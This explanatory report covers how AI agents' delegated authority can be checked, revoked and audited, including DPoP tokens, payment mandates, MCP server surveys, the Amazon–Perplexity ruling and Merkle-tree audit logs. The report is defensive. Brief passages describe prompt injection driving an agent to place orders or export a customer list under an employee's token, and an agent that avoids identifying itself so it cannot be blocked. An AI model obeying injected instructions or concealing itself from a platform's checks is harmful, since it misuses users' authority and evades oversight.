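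Zhu and Wang prove that a "quiescent" verdict is never wrong, given nine assumptions. Several of these require each provider to install the block, list everything it accepted and report truthfully. The server's list of services must also be complete. If a provider offers no way to do these things, no protocol can reach a "quiescent" verdict, because two hotels might look identical from outside while only one of them still has an order waiting to go through.

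The researchers tested the protocol on 17 scripted cases. In each of the three arrangements below, an agent had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it.

| What the researchers did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled the task and received an acknowledgment | 2 | Accepted |
| Also retired the permission, but installed no block | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the permission and installed a block | 2 | Refused |

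All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified, and a separately written checking program agreed with every result. The researchers then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the withdrawal, and recomputed the digital fingerprints each time so that the records would still look intact. The program rejected all 44 altered versions.

This is a small test of whether the software follows its own rules. Everything ran locally, and the "effects" were entries in a file. No real hotel, payment company or agent service took part, and the researchers wrote the cases, the protocol and the checker themselves. The test doesn't show whether providers would build the necessary blocks and receipts, which would cost them money and mainly benefit other people.

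Providers could get much of the benefit by implementing only part of this. The block made the difference in these cases, as the outside gate did in Khan's tests and the repeated check did in Nexus. All three put a check directly before the effect. A hotel that looked up Maya's permission again before confirming a room would have refused her order, even if it did not support quiescence. It could not, however, prove that nothing else was still on its way.

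### Maya's queued order

Suppose the sub-agent sent Maya's order to a booking service at 09:55. The booking service checked the sub-agent's token, found it valid and put the order in a queue. At 10:12, it passed the order to the hotel under its own account. By then the authorization server had canceled Maya's grant, the program's token and the sub-agent's token. The cancellations didn't stop the order, because nobody used those credentials after 09:55.

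Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the server would have listed the queued order at 10:00 as a message in transit. What happened next would have depended on the two companies.

| What the companies do | Verdict | Where this leaves Maya |
|---|---|---|
| The booking service installs its block at 10:05 and discards the order; the hotel installs its own block and has nothing to report | Quiescent | She has no booking |
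| The booking service passes the order on at 10:12; the hotel accepts it, installs its block at 10:15 and signs a receipt | Quiescent | She has a room that she doesn't want |
| The hotel has installed its block, but at 10:10 the order is still in the queue | Not quiescent | She has no booking yet, and the hotel will refuse the order when it arrives |
| The hotel can't install a block or report what it has accepted | Indeterminate | Somebody has to telephone the hotel |

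In the second row, "quiescent" is correct even though the hotel has booked the room, because it means that nothing more can happen under the old permission. An app that translated it as "your booking has been stopped" would mislead her. The app should also show her the receipts.

The last row is probably the most realistic today. A travel company could improve on it without waiting for the whole industry by sending orders only to booking services that agree to let it withdraw them from the queue.

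### What can only be refunded or compensated

Maya's options depend on how far the order had got and what else the agents had done.

| What had happened before the block | What she can still do |
|---|---|
| The order was in a queue | Have the booking service discard it, at no cost |
| The hotel had booked a room with free cancellation | Cancel before the deadline |
| The hotel had charged her for a non-refundable room | Ask for a refund as a favor, or seek compensation from the company that runs the program |
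| The program had written the dates in her calendar | Delete them, though a colleague may already have moved a meeting |
| The sub-agent had sent the hotel her passport number | Ask the hotel to delete it, without being sure that nobody has copied it |

Canceling the room is a new action and needs its own permission, as Zhu and Wang point out for compensation in general. Maya took away the program's authority to deal with the hotel at 10:00, so the program can't cancel the room it has just booked. She can cancel it herself or give the program a new permission that covers only canceling this booking. The app could offer her that choice as soon as the hotel's receipt arrives. It shouldn't issue the new permission without asking her, because she may have withdrawn the old one after losing trust in the program.

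Before anyone cancels or repeats an order, they also have to find out whether it went through. In a test, Nexilume Research made an agent crash just after an outside service had carried out an action but before the agent had recorded it. The six tasks should have produced 36 actions, but restarting without any record of earlier work produced 54. Keeping a record reduced this to 42. The total was 36 only when the outside service also recognized repeated requests and did not carry them out again. The sub-agent should therefore give Maya's order a unique number and use it whenever it checks, retries or cancels the order.

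The order of an agent's steps also affects how much it can undo. The sub-agent could reserve a refundable room first, and wait to pay or send the passport number until the hotel requires it. If Maya changed her mind before then, the hotel would only have to release the room.

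## How a third party checks an agent's authority

An unwanted booking is cheapest to stop before the hotel confirms it. When an order arrives at 10:12, the hotel's software can make six checks using only the order, the credential that came with it and whatever it can look up in about a second.

1. Is the issuer trusted? The hotel finds the issuer's name in the token, looks for it on its own list of accepted authorization servers, and verifies the signature with that server's public key.
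2. Is the token meant for this hotel? The token's "aud" claim has to contain the hotel's own address.
3. Is it in date? The hotel compares the expiry time with its clock.
4. Does the sender hold the right key? The sender has to sign something that only the token's rightful holder could sign.
5. Is the token still live? The hotel asks the authorization server or consults a status list.
6. Does the order fit the token's limits? The hotel compares the price, the dates and the number of rooms with what Maya allowed.

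The hotel should refuse the order if any check fails. Comparing the order with Maya's limits doesn't need a network request, but checking the status of her permission usually does, so the hotel can check the status last and skip the request if the order is outside her limits. Checking the status last also leaves less time for Maya to withdraw her permission between the check and the booking.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
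|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Forged or altered tokens | A trusted server that is dishonest or that attackers control |
| Audience | A token that another service received and tries to reuse | A stolen token that was meant for this hotel |
| Date | Old tokens | A withdrawal before the expiry time |
| Key | A copied token without its key | Malicious code inside the real program |
| Status | A withdrawal that the server has recorded | A withdrawal that hasn't reached the server |
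| Limits | An order for €640 | A €590 room in the wrong town |

### Tokens that work only with a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, so a hotel that accepts one can't check whether the agent presenting it holds the right key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), published by the IETF as RFC 9449, defines a method for adding this check.

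1. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it attaches a short signed message, called a DPoP proof, that includes its public key.
3. The server ties the token to that key.
4. For every request to the hotel, the program signs a new proof. This contains the type of request, the web address it is going to, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
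5. The hotel verifies the signature, compares the proof with the request it has received, and confirms that the key in the proof is the one tied to the token.

When a token is tied to a key, a thief who copies only the token can't sign the proof needed to use it. If Salesforce had tied Drift's tokens to keys held in protected hardware, the intruder in 2025 could not have used the copied tokens without access to those keys.

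DPoP also protects Maya from a dishonest hotel. The hotel receives the program's token and could try it at her calendar provider. The audience check should prevent this, but Fett and colleagues report that many services have found it too cumbersome to issue tokens for a single audience. With DPoP, the hotel would need a proof addressed to the calendar provider, and it can't sign one without the program's key.

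The method also affects how agents hand over work. The travel program can't give a sub-agent just a copy of its token, because the copy is useless without the private key. It could sign every request on the sub-agent's behalf or share the key too, though sharing the key would be a bad idea. It is better to get a separate token tied to the sub-agent's own key, so that the hotel can tell the sub-agent from the travel program.

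However, the proof covers only the type of request and the web address, not the contents of the order. The encrypted connection normally protects the contents, but a compromised gateway that decrypts the hotel's traffic could change €400 to €590 without invalidating the proof. DPoP also shows only that whoever sent the order holds the key the server tied the token to, which doesn't establish who the program is.

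Malicious code inside the program can use the key without stealing it. It can also sign proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use, unless the hotel requires each proof to include a fresh, unpredictable value from the hotel. An attacker who succeeds with prompt injection needs no malicious code, because the program itself signs the misguided order.

### The order at 10:12

Suppose the sub-agent presents a token that the authorization server issued at 09:40. The server is on the hotel's list, the audience is correct, and the token expires at 10:30. The sub-agent signs a valid proof with its own key. The room costs €540 including tax, which is within Maya's limit.

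Five of the six checks pass. Only the status check can show that Maya withdrew her permission twelve minutes earlier. The hotel will book the room unless it runs that check with the server and the server has canceled the sub-agent's token along with the grant.

If Maya had not withdrawn her permission, the order would have passed all six checks. Passing them would prove only that she had allowed the sub-agent to book a room like this one, not that she wanted this particular room.

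### Why strangers are harder to check

Within one company, most of these checks are easy. The company runs the authorization server, so its services already trust the issuer and can reach it quickly. One department sets the rules for every agent, and someone can call it if a token looks odd.

An independent hotel has none of these advantages. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) divides the problem of unknown issuers into acquisition, which means obtaining the other organization's public keys, and binding, which means establishing that those keys belong to the organization they appear to represent. Software can solve acquisition by publishing keys where anyone can find them. But a hotel that downloads a key from a website called "trusted-travel.example" still doesn't know who runs the website.

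According to Reece, no technical mechanism can entirely remove this uncertainty at first contact. Later dealings take less work, because the hotel needs to establish who the company is only once, and the company can then use its old key to vouch for a new one. The hotel must still judge whether the company obtains its customers' consent properly.

In a federation, organizations agree in advance to accept one another's credentials under common rules, as many universities do so that visiting researchers can log in. If 1,000 hotels each made a separate agreement with each of 50 agent companies, they would need 50,000 agreements. A shared federation would need only 1,050 memberships, but somebody would have to run it and decide whom to admit. It also wouldn't help a hotel check an agent from outside the federation.

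With verifiable credentials, the hotel needs to trust only whoever signed the credential, such as a bank that vouches for Maya or an auditor that vouches for the agent's operator. The hotel doesn't need an agreement with the operator.

Reece's draft sets out what a more general solution would have to do, without proposing one.

| Approach | What the hotel needs beforehand | What it can then verify | What remains difficult |
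|---|---|---|---|
| Federation | Membership and common rules | That a member issued the credential | Agents from outside the federation |
| Verifiable credentials | A list of trusted issuers | The issuer's statements and the holder's key | Choosing the issuers and keeping up with revocations |
| Reece's requirements | No agreement specific to the transaction | The whole delegation chain, with no handover widening the authority | First contact, and building a system that meets the requirements |

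One of the draft's requirements is meant to stop an agent from applying a permitted action to the wrong person's property. Suppose Maya and Tom have each allowed the booking sub-agent they share to cancel bookings. When it asks to cancel a room for Maya, the hotel should check both that the sub-agent may cancel bookings for her and that this booking is hers. Otherwise, a confused or manipulated sub-agent could use Maya's permission to cancel Tom's room.

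Another requirement is that the hotel be able to decide without contacting the organization that issued the authority. Reece's reasons are that introspection adds delay, depends on another server and reduces privacy. Reece acknowledges that this requirement conflicts with prompt revocation and asks for a limit on how old the hotel's information may be. A limit of 15 minutes could still let Maya's order through. But the hotel only has to be able to decide without contacting the issuer, so it may still ask about an expensive order.

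For some actions, the draft also requires fresh approval from a person, tied to the exact action and usable only once. A refused request must not use up the approval. Otherwise, an attacker could repeatedly submit orders that almost matched the one Maya had approved, and she would have to approve the real one again after each refusal. Two existing systems, EMILIA and OASNT, meet parts of this requirement, but neither fully preserves the need for approval as authority passes down the delegation chain. An agent further down the chain might therefore present authority that no longer shows that a person must approve the action.

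The draft is one person's proposal, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Reece has also disclosed a patent application related to the section containing the requirements, according to IETF records. Companies may want to know the licensing terms before they build on those requirements.

### What a merchant can verify about a payment

Methods for checking an agent's authority are further along in payments than in most other uses, partly because merchants and banks already have a network for deciding whether to accept a stranger's card. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's permission in signed "mandates". *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AP2 with the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, which standardizes checkout by agents, and with Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants authenticate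 agents. The three protocols worked as follows when they were first published in autumn 2025.

| Protocol | What is signed, and by whom | What the merchant can verify |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The merchant signs the contents of the cart, and the user signs an approval of the cart and payment. If she will be absent, she signs her conditions in advance | That the user's key approved these terms and that nobody has changed them |
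| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its web requests with a key that Visa lists in a directory | That a recognized agent recently sent this request to this merchant |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The agent's platform signs its checkout requests; the user clicks to approve but signs nothing herself | That the request came from the platform, and that the payment company will accept a payment token limited to this merchant and a maximum amount |

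AP2 gives the hotel the best evidence of what Maya agreed to, because her own signature covers the terms. The Trusted Agent Protocol gives better evidence of which agent is calling. The hotel could use them together, since a signature from a recognized agent doesn't prove that Maya approved a particular price.

But a valid signature doesn't show that Maya still agrees. Her mandate from 1 June would look the same on 10 June even if she had withdrawn it. The Agentic Commerce Protocol has an advantage here because the merchant has to send the payment token to a payment company, which can refuse it. That works only if somebody has told the payment company about the withdrawal.

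A genuine mandate can also cause problems if someone uses it twice. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026), examines how this could happen under AP2. If a hotel's reply gets lost, an agent may send the same mandate again and pay twice. An intruder might find mandates in a company's error logs. Where several merchants share a payment processor, someone could redirect a mandate from one merchant to another. AP2 gives mandates an expiry time but, according to the paper, doesn't require the recipient to ensure that each is used only once. It also leaves whoever runs the system to check that a mandate matches the merchant.

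One solution puts a verifier between the agent and the merchant. The mandate contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The verifier recomputes the hash from the request and compares it with the one in the mandate. It then looks up the mandate's unique number in a register and marks it as used in a single uninterruptible step, so if two copies arrive together, only one can succeed.

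In simulations, the researchers compared four versions of the verifier.

| Version | Same mandate sent twice | Mandate redirected elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With the hash check | Accepted | Refused |
| With the register | Refused | Accepted |
| With both | Refused | Refused |

The full version blocked every attack in the test and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. The blocking result is unsurprising, because the test used two kinds of attack and the checks were designed to stop exactly those. The short processing time is the more useful result, although it was measured with a simulated merchant, not a real payment system.

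The verifier also remembers used numbers for only 60 seconds, a limit the researchers set, and rejects any mandate older than that. This keeps the register small, at about 12 megabytes even in their largest test, but the verifier would reject anything Maya signed nine days earlier. A server that held her original permission would have to issue a new mandate for each purchase, which would be a good time to check whether she had changed her mind.

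### Reserving the money before spending it

Using each mandate only once doesn't stop an agent from overspending with several mandates. Suppose two sub-agents each try to book a €400 room for Maya at different hotels. Each order is below €600, so each hotel would accept the order it received if it checked only the price.

Blackburn and colleagues, who work for the identity company ChainIT, propose reserving the money first. Their example is a company's purchasing agent that has $5,000 left to spend this month and submits two $4,000 payments at the same moment. If each request simply read the balance, both would find enough money. Instead, a single ledger handles them one after the other and accepts a new payment of $a$ only if

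$$S + R + a \le B,$$

where $S$ is the amount already spent, $R$ is the amount reserved for other payments, and $B$ is the total budget. The first $4,000 request succeeds. The second fails because it would bring the total to $8,000.

In simplified form, a payment goes through these steps.

1. The agent proposes a payment, and the system computes a hash of its exact details, including the recipient, the amount and the currency.
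2. The system checks the agent's authority, the company's rules and whether its information about revocations is recent enough.
3. It reserves the money.
4. If the payment is outside the agent's limits, the system asks people with authority of their own to approve that exact hash.
5. It issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
6. The software that connects to the bank or card network recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

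The hash protects against a common fraud in which someone changes the supplier's bank account after a manager has approved an invoice. The new account produces a different hash, so the approval no longer applies.

This is a company's description of its own product, and it includes no test results. Reserving money before spending it is an old and sound idea, but it requires every payment to go through the same ledger. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the design also wouldn't help if an authorized manager approved a fraudulent invoice in good faith.

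### What deployed servers check

Many services that agents use today make few of these checks. Two studies from 2026 examined MCP servers, which connect agents to tools and data. Both covered only servers reachable over the internet, not those running on a user's computer.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live MCP servers by sending an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidates found through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found that one was not an MCP server. About 41% of the live servers required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30% used OAuth.

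In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) drew on eleven sources, including software registries, directories of MCP servers and search engines. Four scans in July found 640 servers. Padilla tested 414 of them, and 380 of those (about 92%) lacked OAuth.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Sources searched | 2 | 11 |
| Servers in the sample | 7,973 | 414 |
| Share without OAuth | 70% | 92% |
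| Main test | How the server authenticates its callers | Attempts to trigger security flaws |

Some of the 380 servers without OAuth used fixed tokens or API keys, though many of those tokens were empty or easy to guess. Padilla sometimes calls all 380 "unauthenticated", which overstates the result. Only one scan counted servers whose tools anyone could use without a credential, and it found 106 out of 464, or about 23%.

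Sampling differences probably explain much of the gap. Padilla left out servers that answered the first message with an authentication error, which is how a well-protected server often responds to an unknown client, so the tested group contained too few servers that use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues recorded authentication behavior and kept thousands of protected servers in their sample. The studies also used different sources and dates, and the population changes quickly. In one of Padilla's scans, 42% of the servers had disappeared three days later.

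The larger study gives a better estimate of how common OAuth is, but neither study shows how much risk an ordinary user faces, because both count an abandoned experiment and a busy commercial service equally. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names, telephone numbers and physical addresses.

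A server that uses OAuth may still implement it incorrectly. The same researchers tested 119 servers with OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common type, found in about 97% of the servers, concerned how they let unfamiliar programs register themselves. But these 119 were a small and unusual part of the 2,428 servers with OAuth. The researchers considered only servers that allowed automatic registration, and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, which may have been better protected.

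A fixed API key allows very little of the hotel's procedure. The server can look up the key and perhaps find that someone has canceled it. The key has no expiry date, spending limit or named principal unless the operator adds them, and it works for anyone who copies it.

### What a browser agent presents

An agent that works through a browser might not present a credential of its own. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. According to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser then carries out those instructions in the user's logged-in session.

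Amazon's checks all succeed in this case because Amazon issued the session, the session is live, and the customer may buy whatever her account allows. But the checks don't show that she delegated the purchase or set a limit of €600. Reece points out the same gap in the draft's requirements, which are based on the assumption that an agent can act only through the authority it presents. If the agent can also use its principal's password or session, even a perfect delegation token doesn't prove that it stayed within the token's limits.

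A browser normally describes itself to websites in a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The string would have been weak proof anyway, because any program can copy it. A signed request, as in Visa's protocol, is much harder to fake, but a company that expects its agent to be blocked has little reason to have it sign requests.

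### May a service refuse an authorized agent?

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. It complained that Perplexity's assistant, Comet, didn't disclose when software was shopping for a customer, and that Perplexity had refused to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The dispute was partly about whose permission mattered. On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Comet from Amazon because Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, even if Amazon's customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

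The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused that order within days and overturned it on 4 August. It held that Perplexity does not itself "access" Amazon's computers through its agent (Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). On this view, Perplexity's users access Amazon. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) add that the court found Amazon unlikely to succeed under the California law either. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

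The ruling concerned a temporary order and did not decide the whole lawsuit. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its decision to the facts before it and set no general rule about AI agents or other kinds of liability. The ruling therefore doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, and it leaves open whether Amazon could block them by technical means or enforce its terms of use against the customers who use them.

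*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives reasons for and against overriding a customer's choice to use an agent. Automated visitors can overload a service and make fraud harder to detect, since a bank or shop often recognizes a thief by unusual behavior. An agent that reads its user's messages may expose information about the people who wrote them. Platforms also lose money when an agent skips their advertisements, but this is a weaker reason to override the customer's choice than fraud or other people's privacy.

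The argument for users is that if Maya may search for a room and book it by hand, she isn't asking for new access when she asks software to do it for her. A platform that can ban such software can also protect its own products from competition. Perplexity accused Amazon of this in its appeal, arguing that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The possibility of a ban also discourages investment, because a developer may spend a year making an agent work well with a platform and then suddenly lose access.

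Zhang and Xu describe a user's "delegation right". It would let a user authorize software to do what her account already allows, provided that she could revoke the permission and the software acted as her representative within set limits. The right wouldn't cover bypassing security systems, exceeding request limits or collecting other people's data. They favor a compromise in which agents that meet published standards get protected access and the platform may refuse all others.

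Their economic model shows how the compromise could preserve investment without making platforms accept unsafe agents. The simulations use illustrative values, so they can't show how large the benefit would be on Amazon. The result also depends on who writes the standards. If Amazon wrote them alone, it could set conditions that only its own agent met, and expensive certification could shut out small developers.

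The compromise is most persuasive when applied to large platforms that customers can't easily replace. Maya can take her booking to another hotel, and a hotel with six rooms may reasonably prefer to deal with people. The law on powers of attorney doesn't require the hotel to accept an agent. A marketplace with millions of customers has more power over them and can better afford to check agents properly.

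An agent that identifies itself honestly is currently at a disadvantage, because the platform can block it, while an agent that uses the customer's session without saying so may get through. Platforms that want agents to sign their requests should therefore publish their conditions for access and accept the agents that meet them.

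## Keeping a record that others can audit

The hotel's software has about a second to check the order at 10:12, but if Maya disputes the bill in September, someone who saw none of this has to work out what authority she gave, who passed it on and when she withdrew it. They need an audit trail, a set of linked records that let an outsider reconstruct who authorized each action and who carried it out.

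### What ordinary logs leave out

Most services already log the requests they receive, but a log can attribute a request to the wrong party. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026), a security blog post, describes a hypothetical agent that reads a malicious web page and exports a company's customer list. The agent uses an employee's token, so the log shows that employee running a permitted export at 2 a.m. No field shows that unattended software ran the export because of an instruction on a web page. Any service that sees only the user's credentials would produce the same log.

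A log that names the agent may still record only one event. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a payment system whose log reads "payment executed". The entry is accurate, but it doesn't show who wanted the payment, whether that person approved the amount, or how many agents passed the instruction along. Other companies may hold those details under different identifiers.

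The party holding the log may also be the one under suspicion. If the travel company owes Maya compensation for the handover at 09:40, it has a reason to alter or delete its record of that handover before anyone asks for it. A human attorney who must keep accounts has the same temptation.

Many of the servers that agents use can't record a verified caller in their logs. When Zhou and colleagues examined MCP servers, those that required no authentication could log a network address and a request, but not whose agent sent it. At most about 59% of the servers could have logs that identify callers reliably, and the true share may be lower because the study didn't measure logging.

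### Four types of record

Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, have submitted a draft architecture to the IETF. Its second version appeared on 7 September 2026. The architecture mostly combines existing standards, including OAuth, and adds four types of record.

| Record type | What it captures | Example from Maya's booking |
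|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | Maya approves up to €600 for one hotel |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it takes effect | The hotel receives an order |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The program hands the booking to the sub-agent |
| Authorization transition | A change in permission, such as a grant, an extra approval, a narrowing, a revocation or an expiry | Maya withdraws her permission |

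Authorization transitions are the least familiar of these. An ordinary system stores a user's current permissions, so anyone who looked up Maya's in September would learn only that the travel program has none. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat permission as something that changes over time, and each record contains the state before the change and the state after it. An auditor can then find the permission in force at any time $t$:

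$$A(t) = \text{the new state in the last transition at or before } t.$$

At 09:59 on 10 June, $A(t)$ includes booking a hotel and writing to the calendar. At 10:12 it is empty.

Storing both states also exposes some gaps. Suppose Maya had removed the calendar permission on 5 June and the record of this was missing. The next record would start from a state without calendar access, which wouldn't match the end of the record before it. But if the missing record is the last one, there is no later record to show a mismatch. A server that lost the record of Maya's withdrawal would then have a history that looked complete and showed her permission as still active. The server should therefore give her a signed copy of the record as soon as she presses "withdraw".

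### Linking the records

Records from different companies are useful together only if an auditor can tell that they belong to the same job. In the draft, every record of a job contains the same trace identifier. Each record also contains a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to the recorded one. With both, an auditor can start from the hotel's record of an order and follow the parent identifiers back to Maya's approval.

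The agents pass these identifiers along with their requests, either inside an access token or in HTTP headers, which carry information about a web request. Software engineers already use a similar standard, W3C Trace Context, to trace slow requests through a company's own systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend it to include who is acting, for whom, and with what permission.

They also add a plain list of everyone who has handled the job, such as Maya, the travel program and the sub-agent. This list is easy to copy into a log, but it is not evidence by itself, since a dishonest agent could write any names in it. The evidence is in the signed token, where the "act" claim names the agents.

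No central service joins the records, so the method works only if every participant copies the identifiers correctly. Maya's program would have to keep her identifiers from 1 June until it started work on 10 June. If it began a new trace that day, or if a booking service dropped the identifier, the auditor would have two unconnected sets of records and would have to match them by time and price.

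### Why each party keeps its own records

In the draft, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. One of Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples shows why. A user asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. To get a refund, she has to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

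If every agent keeps records, an auditor can compare the instruction each agent received with the one it passed on. If the user's agent and the travel agency's agent both recorded the instruction as "cheapest fare", but the agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the agency is at fault. If only the agency had kept records, it could claim that the user's agent had requested business class.

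The hotel's record of Maya's order is especially valuable because it shows what the hotel received, regardless of what the sub-agent later says it sent. The draft requires services to record requests as they observe them. An agent's own records still help find faults, but Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that these records can't stop the agent's operator from denying something later.

For that reason, the architecture puts a separate auditing service between the participants and whoever examines the records. This service converts the records to a common format, signs them and stores them. However, the draft lets one company take on several of these roles, which is cheaper but makes it easier for the company to falsify its own records.

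Alternatively, each agent can keep its own store and send copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. The draft acknowledges that this requires more trust than an independent store does. But if a company later changed a record, anyone who compared it with the other side's copy could see the change.

### Maya's morning in six records

These six records use the draft's types. Each would contain the same trace identifier.

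| Record | Time | Kept by | Type | Contents | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | 1 June | Maya's software | Interaction | Maya approves one hotel up to €600 and calendar access, until 30 June | – |
| auth-1 | 1 June | Authorization server | Authorization transition | Permission changes from none to what Maya approved | int-1 |
| del-1 | 10 June, 09:40 | Travel program | Delegation | The sub-agent may book one hotel up to €600, until 10:30 | auth-1 |
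| auth-2 | 10 June, 10:00 | Authorization server | Authorization transition | Permission changes to none, at Maya's request | auth-1 |
| act-1 | 10 June, 10:12 | Sub-agent | Action | Sends the hotel an order for €540 | del-1 |
| act-2 | 10 June, 10:12 | Hotel | Action | Receives the order, checks the token's signature and expiry time, and accepts | act-1 |

Without auth-2, the other five describe an ordinary booking within Maya's limits. It is the record that proves the order came too late, when an auditor compares its time with the time in act-2. In a format like the draft's, it would look like this:

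```json
{
  "event_id": "auth-2",
  "trace_id": "maya-hotel",
  "parent_id": "auth-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-06-10T10:00:00Z",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "previous_state": { "scope": ["hotel_booking", "calendar.write"] },
  "new_state": { "scope": [] },
  "trigger": { "type": "user_revocation" },
  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "maya" }
}
```

The parent identifiers don't show whether the order or the withdrawal came first. Both can be traced to the original grant, the order by way of the handover, but no identifier links them directly to each other. The auditor therefore has to rely on timestamps from two companies' clocks. A twelve-minute gap is far larger than the usual error between computer clocks, but if the gap had been two seconds, the auditor couldn't tell from the timestamps which came first.

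The hotel could provide better evidence by checking a status list and including the list's hash in its own record. If the list already showed the withdrawal, the order must have come later, because nobody can compute the hash of a list that doesn't exist yet. This would work even if both clocks were wrong, though it would also show that the hotel had ignored the list.

The record act-2 matters more than auth-2 in deciding who pays. It shows that the hotel checked only the signature and the expiry time, which supports both the hotel's claim that it didn't know of the withdrawal and Maya's reply that the hotel could easily have found out. For her claim against the travel company, del-1 is the useful record because it is the only one that shows she agreed to a sub-agent.

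### Making changes detectable

Each of these records is only a piece of text, which its keeper could edit. A signature stops anyone else from changing it, but the authorization server could sign a new version of auth-2 with the time changed to 10:20. To make this detectable, the server can link its records in a hash chain. If $r_i$ is the server's $i$-th record and $H$ is a hash function, the server computes

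$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(r_i)),$$

so that every value depends on all the records before it. Changing the time of Maya's withdrawal changes the value for that record and every later one.

The server could still recompute the whole chain in a moment, so the chain protects Maya only if someone else copied its latest value before the server changed the record. Suppose the server sends that value to an outside auditor every 15 minutes, including at 10:15. If the server rewrites the withdrawal in September, the value it computes for 10:15 will no longer match the auditor's copy.

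A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that it contains a particular record. To get from Maya's record to the latest value, the auditor needs the hash of every record that came after hers. In a chain of a million records, that is half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes at the usual 32 bytes each, to prove one withdrawal.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by hashing records in pairs. With eight records, it works as follows.

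1. The server hashes each record, which gives eight hashes, $H_1$ to $H_8$.
2. It joins neighboring hashes and hashes each pair. This gives four, $H_{12}$, $H_{34}$, $H_{56}$ and $H_{78}$.
3. It does the same again to get $H_{1234}$ and $H_{5678}$, and once more to get a single hash called the root.
4. It publishes the root.

Suppose Maya's withdrawal is record 5. To prove it is in the tree, the server gives the auditor the record and three hashes, $H_6$, $H_{78}$ and $H_{1234}$. The auditor hashes the record to get $H_5$, joins it with $H_6$ to get $H_{56}$, joins that with $H_{78}$ to get $H_{5678}$, and joins that with $H_{1234}$. If the result equals the published root, the record is in the tree exactly as the server presented it. The auditor does not see the contents of the other seven records.

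For $n$ records, the proof needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes, so doubling the number of records adds only one hash. About 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough for a million records, since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$.

The root has to be public, or at least known to several people. Otherwise, a dishonest server could keep two trees and show Maya the root of one that contains her withdrawal and the hotel the root of one that doesn't. They would notice the difference if they compared roots. As the tree grows, the server can supply a similarly short proof that the new version contains everything in the old one, unchanged. Public logs of website certificates have used this method for years to expose certificates that an authority should never have issued.

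### Attestation and transparency logs

Kühlewind and Birkholz use these ideas in a transparency log, an append-only list that issues a receipt for each record registered in it. Once the authorization server has a receipt for auth-2, nobody can deny that the record existed, with that content, when it was registered. If the receipt dates from 10:01, the server can't have invented the withdrawal in September to help Maya. But a receipt from September would show only that the record existed by September, whatever time is written inside it. The draft therefore calls for important records to be registered before they leave the system that made them, or as soon as there is a connection.

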